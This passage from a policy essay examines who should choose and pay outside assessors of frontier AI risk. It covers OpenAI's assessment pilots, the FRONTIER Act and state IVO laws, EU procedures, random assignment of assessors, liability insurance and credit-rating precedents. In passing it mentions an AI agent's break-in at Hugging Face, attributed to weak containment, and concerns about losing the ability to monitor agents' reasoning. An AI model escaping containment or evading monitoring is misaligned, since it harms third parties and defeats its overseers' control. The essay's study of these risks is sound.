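The pilots are narrower. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. thezvi points out that the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, that the company limits whom they can talk to, and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but OpenAI offered a single training run, which it acknowledges is "less expansive". Even so, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the investigations are valuable.

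OpenAI replies that norms for embedded assessment "have yet to be standardized" and says it is publishing its procedures to help develop them. It also presents the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord, which may well be true, since the signatories promised so little detail. Anthropic agrees that no standards exist for access or reporting. But Anthropic gave METR much wider access a month before OpenAI signed its agreements, so the lack of standards does not by itself explain OpenAI's narrower terms.

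OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would cover how test results inform release decisions. That would bring an outsider much closer to the point where the company chooses between estimates.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, after the promise and before the pilots. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him verbally it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni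 said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing intellectual property. On 8 October the three published a letter urging OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers.

OpenAI answered the next day that its investigation had found breaches of its rules on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding them, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company generally keeps employment matters private and has not specified what the researchers did, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

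Either way, employees need to know what they may tell an assessor. Anthropic lets staff share anything outside a short list of categories, which is easier to follow than a rule that requires engineers to guess which facts are sensitive.

### When the assessment arrives

An assessor's disagreement can change a release decision only if it arrives in time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) came out in May, when the model had been in use for about three months, and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August report on 20 October and 5 November, and labelled both external reviews rather than embedded assessments. Transluce starts work at OpenAI only in December and Apollo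 has four months, so neither is likely to report before 2027.

Criticism published after a release still has some value. A company that expects METR to publish may write a more careful report the next time, or run a test it would otherwise have skipped. But the company can still release a model, collect the revenue and answer the criticism afterwards. METR has asked for timely publication. A stricter contract could require the developer to wait for the assessor's report before releasing a model, but an assessor could then delay the release by working slowly. Developers would then have even more reason to choose an assessor they expected to be quick and agreeable.

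## The case for letting a licensed or public body choose

Even an assessor with full access and the right to publish has to think about next year's contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an assessor with bad news would ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" Supporters of a third view think no contract can remove that worry while the developer picks and pays the assessor. They want someone with no stake in the release to choose, either a government-licensed private body or the government itself.

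Proposals for outside assessment vary in how much power they would take from the developer. A law could transfer any of six powers: licensing assessors, assigning them to models, paying them, setting the question they answer, choosing which of their estimates count, and deciding whether to release the model. Most American proposals would transfer little beyond licensing.

Licensing alone still lets a developer influence the risk estimate it relies on. If a government licenses ten assessors, the developer can hire the one whose past assessments were mildest and get a favorable opinion with official standing. If officials assign the assessor but the developer sets her fee, she still has a reason to please it. The question she is asked also matters, because an assessor who has to say only whether a company followed its own safety policy can honestly answer yes about a model she thinks has a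 2% chance of contributing to a catastrophe. And a developer that decides which estimates count can ignore even excellent assessors.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed the best-known plan, which they call regulatory markets. The government would set safety outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. The government would supervise the regulators and could withdraw the licence of any that lets its clients fall short of the outcomes.

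The policy writer Dean Ball has proposed a similar scheme, and a nonprofit called Fathom turned it into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. In Fathom's version, private independent verification organisations (IVOs) check whether developers meet the government's safety outcomes. The reasoning is that legislators understand AI less well than developers do, and any test they wrote into law would soon be out of date. IVOs could change their tests as models change, and competition would give them a reason to improve. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on AI companies for revenue would have an incentive to "start rubber-stamping stuff".

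But IVOs would still compete for the developers' business, and a developer in a hurry may prefer a lenient IVO to a rigorous one. The threat of losing a licence is supposed to deter leniency. It could work well for self-driving cars, because officials could compare the crash rates of cars that different regulators had approved. It works much less well for catastrophes, which are too rare to show that an estimate is far too low. Officials could repeat some of the IVO's assessments, but they would then need much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to spare them.

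### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July with drafting help from Fathom. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs. Applicants would have to show their independence from the AI industry and submit their methods for approval. Any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to retain an IVO.

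A developer required to "retain" an IVO chooses the IVO and, as AI Frontiers points out, normally pays it. Few companies are large enough for the requirement to apply. If it applied to five developers and the government licensed five IVOs, each IVO would have one client on average, and losing that client could put it out of business.

Under the bill, an IVO must judge whether the developer has reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test weighs costs against benefits instead of setting a fixed risk limit, and it doesn't specify whose estimate to use. In the earlier example, where a release brings $10 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion, the model passes if the estimated risk is 0.02% and fails if it is 2%. The test also requires an estimate of the benefits, and the developer will probably supply most of the evidence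 for it.

The IVO reports to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommended fixes, and the IVO has seven more days to say whether that is enough. The bill does not require the developer to adopt the fixes, though later regulations could. A release does not have to wait for a report, so a company could launch a model one month after an assessment and five months before the next. But if the IVO decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within a week.

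Only the Secretary of Commerce could stop a release, by finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", so a developer could fail its IVO's assessment and still lawfully release the model. An IVO that sees such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewal would require a new finding, and the Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer challenged it. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and the underlying risk must be foreseeable and material. Courts would have to decide whether a 2% estimate fits that description.

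Beyond licensing, the bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to check an earlier one, and the wording seems to let the order go to an IVO that the developer did not choose. If officials used this power often, the first IVO would know that another IVO might repeat its work. The Under Secretary can also review redactions that seem too broad, which takes some control over publication away from the developer.

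An IVO loses its licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate protections, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. But victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for wilful misconduct, so it would face no damages for an honest but careless estimate that was far too low.

### State laws and rival bills

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September, according to the bill's text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and its author's announcement, the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AI Frontiers incorrectly writes that the bill failed in the 2026 session. Its essay describes a version that would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met an accredited body's standards, but the law that passed doesn't include that protection. A court may treat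 an audit as relevant evidence, but not as conclusive.

Under SB 813, a state agency will designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), and it has until January 2028 to write the application rules. Hiring an IVO is voluntary, and a company that hires one can pay market rates as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The working groups that advise on standards must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, so developers' staff will help write the rules for their own assessors. AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day as SB 813, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

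Connecticut's pilot lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). Certification by an IVO would help a company in court but not fully protect it. AI Frontiers expects that developers will choose and pay the IVOs there too.

Federal law could override some of this. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. Its sponsors named Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as targets. On 19 November Trahan released a revised outline that would preserve state laws that are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She may go ahead without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026),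 and Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January.

Other bills would have the government review models. The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would send models to the National Security Agency (NSA) before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and that a developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before deploying the model. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing by the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

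| Measure | Who approves assessors | Who picks | Who pays | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce Department | Developer | Normally the developer | Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk |
| California's SB 813 | State agency | Developer, if it wants an IVO | Developer may pay | No new power |
| Connecticut's pilot | State consumer-protection department | Normally the developer | Normally the developer | No new power |
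| American AI Security Act | No licensing; the NSA reviews | The law names the NSA | Government | Government, if the NSA meets its deadline |

Developers have mostly supported the measures that let them keep choosing. OpenAI told one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors that it backed the IVO provision, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the two California bills. A company may sincerely want competent outside review, so this support does not show that the bills are weak. Anthropic has also proposed stronger measures. Its draft federal bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), and Amodei's November outline would let the government block models found unsafe in independent tests.

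The power to block matters because an assessment alone may change nothing. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, has said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) also reports that a paper she co-wrote warns of capture, in which an industry gains control over those meant to check it.

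### The European route

The European Union's AI Act also leaves the first choice of assessor with the developer, but it gives independent scientists a way to alert the regulator. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. The code specifies when they need an independent assessment (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*).

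Under the code, a developer must have qualified external evaluators test its model unless the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process, or the developer searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment. Because the developer runs the search and appoints the evaluator, it could avoid outside testing by not searching hard.

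The European Commission selects the members of the EU AI Act's scientific panel, who must be independent of AI providers and declare their interests. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at European level, it can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert". The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and if necessary require the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

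This takes more power away from the developer than an American IVO licence does, because neither the developer nor anyone it pays chooses the scientists. But the panel does not approve releases, and the Commission decides what to do with an alert. The panel also needs a reason for suspicion, which may be hard to find before a launch if only the company has the worrying evidence. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how it would respond.

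### Pooled funding and random assignment

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent nonprofit, and that the fund rather than the developer select and pay the assessors. They draw on the history of the German inspection bodies known as TÜV. These began after a brewery's steam boiler exploded in 1865 and more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers.

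They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. Six companies would provide between $60 million and $300 million a year. That would greatly expand a field in which METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, but it is less than Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest in evaluation. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period, so that none became too attached to one client, and would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

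The plan starts with voluntary contributions, and Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the industry's own Frontier Model Forum convene the founders. A company that disliked the fund's choices could stop contributing, so the fund's managers might avoid assessors known for unfavorable findings. A compulsory levy would fix this. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed charter system includes one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). AI companies would need a public charter to operate, and their fees would pay for a federal authority that oversees them and manages testing.

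A fund's managers may still favour certain assessors, either those who get on well with industry or those who usually find danger. Drawing assessors at random from a qualified pool prevents this, and also stops an assessor from winning the next job by pleasing the company in this one. Researchers have tried random assignment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The United States considered a plan to assign credit raters, then dropped it.

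### How a public body could choose the estimates

The FRONTIER Act has no rule for choosing between assessors who disagree, since each developer needs only one. A fuller law could create a board of five members with fixed terms and no financial ties to AI companies, and fund it with a levy on developers. It might handle a release like this:

1. Before any model arrives, the board publishes its question, its risk limit and its rule for combining estimates. The question might be how likely the model, released in a particular form, is to contribute within a year to an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The limit might be 0.1%.
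2. The developer applies 45 days before it plans to release the model or deploy it widely inside the company. It hands over its risk report and gives assessors access to the model, staff and records. The clock starts only once that access works.
3. The board draws three assessors by lot from a licensed pool and pays each a fixed fee. The developer can reject one only by showing that she has a conflict of interest.
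4. The assessors work separately for 30 days. Each submits an estimate with reasons before seeing the others' figures.
5. The developer's staff have a week to point out factual mistakes. An assessor may then change her estimate, but the board keeps both versions.
6. The board can exclude an estimate only for a reason on a short public list, such as a test of the wrong version, a mistake in the arithmetic or an undeclared conflict. Being far higher or lower than the others is not on the list.
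7. The board applies its rule and publishes the estimates, exclusions and result, leaving out dangerous details. The developer can appeal to a court.

Suppose the three estimates are again 0.02%, 0.08% and 2%, and the board uses the average. If the third assessor assumed an attack that the safeguards now block, the developer's engineers can show her this in step five, and she may lower her estimate. If she stays at 2%, the average is 0.7%, and the developer cannot release the model in that form. It could apply again with a plan to offer the model only to vetted customers. The same three people would assess the new plan, because drawing new assessors each time would let the developer keep applying until it got a favorable panel.

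Drawing assessors at random keeps the developer from choosing the panel, but it makes the decision depend partly on chance. In a pool of 30 assessors, 20 might put the risk at 0.05% and ten at 2%. If the board draws three and uses the median, it blocks the model only when at least two of them give the higher estimate, which happens about 25% of the time. Drawing nine reduces this to about 10%. If the board uses the average instead, one high estimate is enough to block the model, which happens about 72% of the time with three assessors and 99% with nine.

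A larger panel makes the result more predictable, but the combining rule determines what that result is, and the make-up of the pool matters just as much. Whoever licenses the assessors and writes the rule could favour either release or delay for years without intervening in any individual case, and that person may also have a conflict of interest. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, influenced his decisions on chip exports. His department would license IVOs under the FRONTIER Act. One official would find it harder to influence a board that was appointed by several institutions and could change its rule only after public notice.

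### Delay, secrecy and lost expertise

A 45-day process would be a large change for developers. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers two days after announcing the model's Critical rating. Supporters of public review reply that government and developers already consider delays of weeks. President Trump's June 2026 order on AI security asked agencies to design a voluntary scheme that could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

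A fixed deadline stops a slow agency from holding a model indefinitely, but the law must specify what happens if the agency misses it. The American AI Security Act would allow deployment if the government failed to finish its review in time. A developer would then benefit from an overworked reviewer, and might submit several models at once to overload it. The law could instead allow a model whose review is late to go only to vetted users, such as hospitals and water companies that need it to find their own security flaws. That would partly address the concern that delays hold back defenders.

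Supporters of government review think the need for secrecy strengthens their case. Gottheimer says outside testing organisations lack the security clearances needed to replace the government. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, says private organisations cannot handle some of the most sensitive classified material. But it also warns against exaggerating the need for clearances, since many tests of biological risk measure only how well a model gives laboratory guidance and solves practical problems. A board could keep a small pool of people with clearances for the classified questions and use a wider pool for the rest.

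Commercial secrets are harder to protect with three randomly drawn assessors than with one trusted partner, because more people have access. To reduce this risk, the assessors could work on the developer's own servers. The FRONTIER Act would let developers set narrow security rules for IVOs and would exempt the reports they file with the government from freedom-of-information requests.

A more serious objection is that a board may lack expertise. Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that much of the knowledge and data needed to design good tests is in private companies. A board would lose some of it by excluding everyone who recently worked for a developer or owns shares in one. Supporters of a board answer that it can choose the estimates without running the tests itself. The developer's engineers could still run the hardest experiments, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss, while the assessors checked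 their methods. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, makes a similar case for IVOs. It says the specialists would do the assessments, while the Commerce Department would set the licensing criteria and intervene only in an emergency.

Experience in other industries offers some support. Thurnherr and colleagues cite a review of nine auditing systems, which found that government bodies, or private bodies appointed by the public sector, tend to do more of the testing and judging where risks are high and information is sensitive. But too much government involvement could make the system less efficient, according to the same review. The review also does not show that public bodies make more accurate estimates.

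A board would also need enough assessors to draw from at random. If only four organisations could assess a model for biological risk, and two of them had recently worked for its developer, only two would be eligible. The board could not fill a panel of three, and the developer would know both names before it applied.

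## The case for making an insurer stand behind the estimate

Drawing assessors by lot removes their reason to please a developer, but an assessor on a fixed fee still loses nothing if her estimate is ten times too low. Supporters of a fourth view want whoever accepts a low estimate to pay if the harm happens. They would have the law require developers to buy liability insurance, which compensates people a company harms, and the insurer would judge how dangerous the developer's models are.

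Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston and a fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, argues for making an insurer stand behind the estimate in the AI Frontiers essay on developers hiring their own referees. An IVO that wrongly clears a model risks its licence, while an insurer that does so pays the victims out of its own capital. The penalty for a bad audit can be tiny by comparison. Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined just $745,000. Arthur Andersen lost its clients after Enron collapsed, but Scholl says governments have since chosen not to destroy large accounting firms because so few remain.

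Defenders of IVOs often cite Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies billions of products even though manufacturers pay for its tests. Weil replies that Underwriters Laboratories began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. He thinks having manufacturers pay works now because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn, so they want a certification they can trust. AI can harm people who never bought it, such as the owners of a website that someone else's agent attacks.

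### From cover to premium to release

Under Weil's plan, the government sets the minimum amount of cover a developer must carry. When the developer asks for quotes, insurers have their own specialists or outside firms examine its models, safeguards and plans. Each insurer willing to take the risk then names a premium and conditions, such as closer monitoring of agents. A developer that can't get the required cover at a price it will pay must change its plans or hold back the release.

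A policy would last a year and cover the company's whole operation, so small updates would not need new approval. The developer would need a new assessment for a large training run, a decision to let anyone download a model's weights, or abilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated. The developer would still choose its insurer, but the insurer would set the risk estimate. Officials would check that the insurer could pay its claims, which takes much less knowledge of AI than judging a model.

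Suppose the law requires $10 billion of cover, and the only possible harm is an accident that would cost exactly that much. If the chance of the accident is 0.1% a year, the insurer's expected loss is $10 million a year. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is $100 million. Suppose also that the insurer charges a premium equal to its expected loss. A developer that expects the release to add $50 million a year to its profits, before paying the premium, would go ahead if the premium were $10 million but not if it were $100 million. An insurer that accepts an estimate of 0.1% when the true chance is 1% undercharges by $90 million a year.

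The actual premium would be higher, because investors want a return for keeping $10 billion available. If they asked for 5% a year on top of expected losses, the premium would be $510 million at the lower risk and $600 million at the higher one. A tenfold difference in risk would then raise the premium by less than a fifth. An insurer with many unrelated risks can back several of them with the same capital and charge less for it, so its premiums would depend more on its risk estimates.

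The insurer also cares only about harms for which a court would make the developer pay. Weil and Arnold (2025) warned in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance without liability would probably not make companies bear the costs they cause. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that under current law a developer is generally liable only if it neglected a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. There may be no such precaution for a new kind of AI failure. If victims had a one-in-four chance of winning, a 1% annual risk of a $10 billion accident would cost the insurer an average of $25 million a year instead of $100 million. The premium would therefore reflect the risk of losing a lawsuit, which may be much smaller than the risk to the public.

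### Would insurers estimate the risk well?

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. Weil answers that insurers have covered new risks before, including satellite launches and nuclear reactors that had never melted down. They need only a price at which they are willing to take the risk, not the exact probability. They can charge more when a model is hard to evaluate, which gives the developer a reason to open it to inspection.

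Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. In 2012 the US government hoped that insurers would learn which security measures worked and reward companies that adopted them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, found that most insurers instead set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. The insurers relied on questionnaires, which might show that a company used multi-factor authentication but not that it had overlooked some old accounts. Proper inspections cost money, and insurers competing for a growing market tended to skip them. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 then surprised the industry. Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar problems with AI insurance and want the government to require audits, tests and incident reports.

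Cyber insurance is an inexact comparison because a cyber insurer may have thousands of clients, each paying too little to justify weeks of testing, while a few AI developers could each pay for a thorough assessment. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) argues that cyber insurers failed because they never had good inspection tools, shared incident data or standards they could audit against. It recommends building these for AI and having independent verification organizations (IVOs) do the verification. Insurers would then depend on the quality of the IVOs' work, but they would have their own money at stake when deciding whether to trust it.

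Insurers might still not discover a mistake for years. An insurer that charged a tenth of the right price for a 1% yearly risk would probably look profitable for a decade, and by then the managers who wrote the policy might have collected their bonuses and left.

Developers would also look for the cheapest cover, much as bond sellers have looked for the most favorable rating. If the three estimators from the earlier example worked for rival insurers, their estimates of 0.02%, 0.08% and 2% would imply expected losses of $2 million, $8 million and $200 million on $10 billion of cover. The developer would buy from the first. Weil replies that an insurer that underprices eventually loses money, but the loss would come after the insurer had approved the release.

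Requiring more cover than one insurer can provide would keep a developer from relying only on the most optimistic insurer. If the law required $10 billion of cover and no insurer could risk more than $1 billion, the developer would have to satisfy at least ten insurers, including the tenth most optimistic. The law would also have to deal with captives, insurers that a company owns and uses to cover itself. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both explored using them. A developer insured only by its own captive would again be choosing its own risk estimate, though with its own money behind it.

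### Losses too large to pay

An insurer can't lose more than it has. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and accepts that no private fund could pay for an AI catastrophe on that scale. In the earlier example, a $5 trillion catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, so the expected harm is $100 billion a year. An insurer that has promised at most $10 billion expects to pay $200 million a year, or one five-hundredth of that harm. It would still want to know whether the chance was 2% or 0.02%. But it would have no financial reason to ask for a safeguard that cut the damage from $5 trillion to $50 billion, because it would pay $10 billion either way.

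Many smaller claims can exhaust an insurer too if they arrive together. Insurers normally rely on most customers not having an accident in the same year. But thousands of hospitals, banks and law firms may use the same AI model, so one fault could harm all of them at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could handle a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's error, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

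Investors outside the industry could supply more capital through catastrophe bonds. They would put up money, earn interest on it, and lose it if a defined disaster happened. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes that developers pay more interest if they score worse on an independent index of safety practices, similar to a credit rating. But someone would have to choose and pay the people who compile the index, which brings back the conflict of interest that insurance was supposed to remove.

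Weil's proposal works best for what he calls the "insurable layer", the harms that insurers can afford to cover and courts can trace to a developer, such as an escaped AI agent shutting down a hospital chain. For larger harms, he wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and face liability for false ones, with public oversight of risks the premium doesn't reflect. He also wants courts to award punitive damages after near misses. If ten near misses happened for every $100 billion catastrophe, charging a developer $10 billion for each near miss would make it pay the expected cost in advance. To set the damages, the court would need its own estimate of how close the disaster had been.

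Weil also argues that many precautions help prevent both small and large harms. Better containment of agents would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face and could prevent a far worse escape. This argument is persuasive for containment and for security against model theft. It is less persuasive for safeguards that matter only in a rare disaster, such as those that stop a model from helping to design a pandemic virus, because an insurer might save little by requiring them.

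After human extinction, nobody could file or pay a claim. Trout (2024) points out that governments couldn't cover existential losses either, and proposes that developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on independent experts' models of the risk. Developers would pay before any disaster, and even if none followed, so the scheme doesn't depend on a working court afterwards. But the experts would choose the estimate without risking their own money, much as they would under a public board. Trout also recommends basing the fee on computing power, adjusted for better algorithms. If that were the only basis, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one for a run of the same size.

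### The nuclear precedent

Private insurers would not cover America's first commercial nuclear plants at a price the operators could pay. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which combined private insurance with a federal backstop and has since been extended to 2065. The Act requires reactor operators to carry insurance and limits what they can owe after an accident. If one reactor has an accident, the operators of all the others can be required to contribute.

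*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), also by Trout, proposes similar rules for AI. Developers would be strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove carelessness, and exclusively liable, so victims could not claim from a developer's suppliers or customers. Liability would also be capped. The cap need not encourage recklessness, because bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. Trout would set the cap well above what the developer could pay by itself and make it insure the difference, so more money would be at stake than under unlimited liability without insurance.

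An AI version might have private insurers pay the first $10 billion of losses, six developers share the next $60 billion, and the government cover anything above that. Each developer would then have a reason to care about its rivals' safety, since another company's accident could cost it $10 billion. Weil favours sharing losses this way and cites the federal terrorism insurance programme as another model for public support.

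If the government covered the worst disasters for free, developers could become less careful. A 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion public payout is worth $1 billion a year to the companies it protects. The government could charge them for this coverage, but officials would need a risk estimate to set the price, so the estimate for the worst disasters would still be a public decision.

CSIS supports a backstop but doubts that lawmakers could simply copy the nuclear one. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites under a single federal regulator, and an accident at one is easy to identify. Tens of thousands of organisations use AI models, often through several suppliers, so it could be hard to establish which losses came from the same fault. The regulator's role also matters for the choice of estimates, because nuclear insurers work alongside an agency that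 licenses and inspects reactors. Their record therefore does not show that insurers could do the agency's job.

### What insurers offered in 2026

In 2026 insurers were selling some AI cover while preparing to exclude AI from many ordinary policies. A standard exclusion for generative AI became available in January. By mid-year, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. CSIS cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage.

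A filing gives an insurer the option to exclude AI, but some insurers may never use it. AIG said it had no current plans to do so. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that customers' bargaining at renewal may greatly affect how widely the exclusions spread. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers it would advise clients to go elsewhere if their insurer imposed the exclusions.

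Specialist cover was available only in small amounts. Munich Re offered up to $50 million against errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up co-founded by a former Anthropic employee, offered up to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in 2025, a fifth of the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic warned investors that the insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

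If a law had required $10 billion of cover in 2026, developers probably couldn't have bought it, however safe their models were. Weil thinks the system is working when a high premium forces a developer to slow down. That is reasonable if the insurer has examined the model and found it dangerous, but a refusal for lack of capital or expertise is not evidence about the model's safety. A law could start with $300 million and raise the requirement as the market grew. But with $300 million of cover, the expected loss is $300,000 a year if the risk is 0.1% and $3 million if it is 1%, and a difference of $2.7 million would hardly affect a large developer's release decision.

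## Does choosing and paying for an estimate bias it? Evidence from credit ratings and bank risk models

People who want someone other than the developer to choose risk estimates assume that whoever chooses can bias the result. Defenders of developer control reply that assessors and companies depend on their credibility, so they won't risk biasing their estimates. AI has too short a record to show who is right, but finance has a long one. Bond issuers have chosen and paid the agencies that rate their debt since the 1970s, and many large banks have used their own estimates of loan risk to calculate their required capital since the 2000s. Some borrowers default every year, so economists can compare the ratings and the banks' estimates with actual defaults.

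### How issuers came to pay for their own ratings

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, from AAA for the safest down through AA, A and BBB. John Moody published the first ratings of securities in 1909, in a book he sold to investors. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) found in *The Value of Ratings* that his grades changed bond yields, although no regulation required anyone to use them.

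In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. Under this arrangement, known as issuer-pays, the seller of a bond chooses the agency and pays its fee. The seller wants a high grade because investors then accept a lower interest rate, and some regulations and contracts bar investors from holding bonds below a certain grade. The agency has an incentive to give a high grade because it wants to rate the seller's next bond.

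Mortgage securities severely strained this arrangement. Banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold investors slices of the pool, called tranches. Holders of the senior tranche were paid first, so they lost money only if a great many homeowners stopped paying. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) did the same with other debts, often tranches of mortgage pools.

To grade a senior tranche, an analyst must judge how likely the loans are to default together. Suppose a pool has two loans, each with a 10% chance of default, and the senior tranche loses money only if both default. The chance of a loss is 1% if the defaults are independent, but 10% if neither borrower ever defaults without the other. Years of rising house prices gave analysts little evidence about which assumption was closer to the truth.

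Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, describe how banks obtained ratings for the CDOs they arranged. A bank could use the rating agency's own software, so it usually knew the probable rating before it asked for one. It then sent the deal's terms to one or more agencies. The prospectus typically made a minimum rating a condition of the sale, so the bank had to redesign the deal if the rating was too low. The bank and the agency could also discuss the agency's assumptions, and if they still disagreed, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and go to another agency.

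Most CDO notes issued before mid-2007 received AAA ratings. Large losses began that summer, and the agencies then downgraded many of the AAA tranches. According to *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010), CDOs backed by other asset-backed securities accounted for 42% of write-downs by financial institutions worldwide. By October 2008, Citigroup had written down $34.1 billion on them.

The collapse alone does not prove that fees biased the ratings. Mortgage lenders had lowered their standards, some borrowers had lied, and many people outside the agencies also failed to foresee how far house prices would fall. An agency chosen by a regulator might have made the same mistakes. To isolate the effect of choosing and paying for a rating, economists need to compare cases where little else differs.

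### How honest estimates can add up to a biased one

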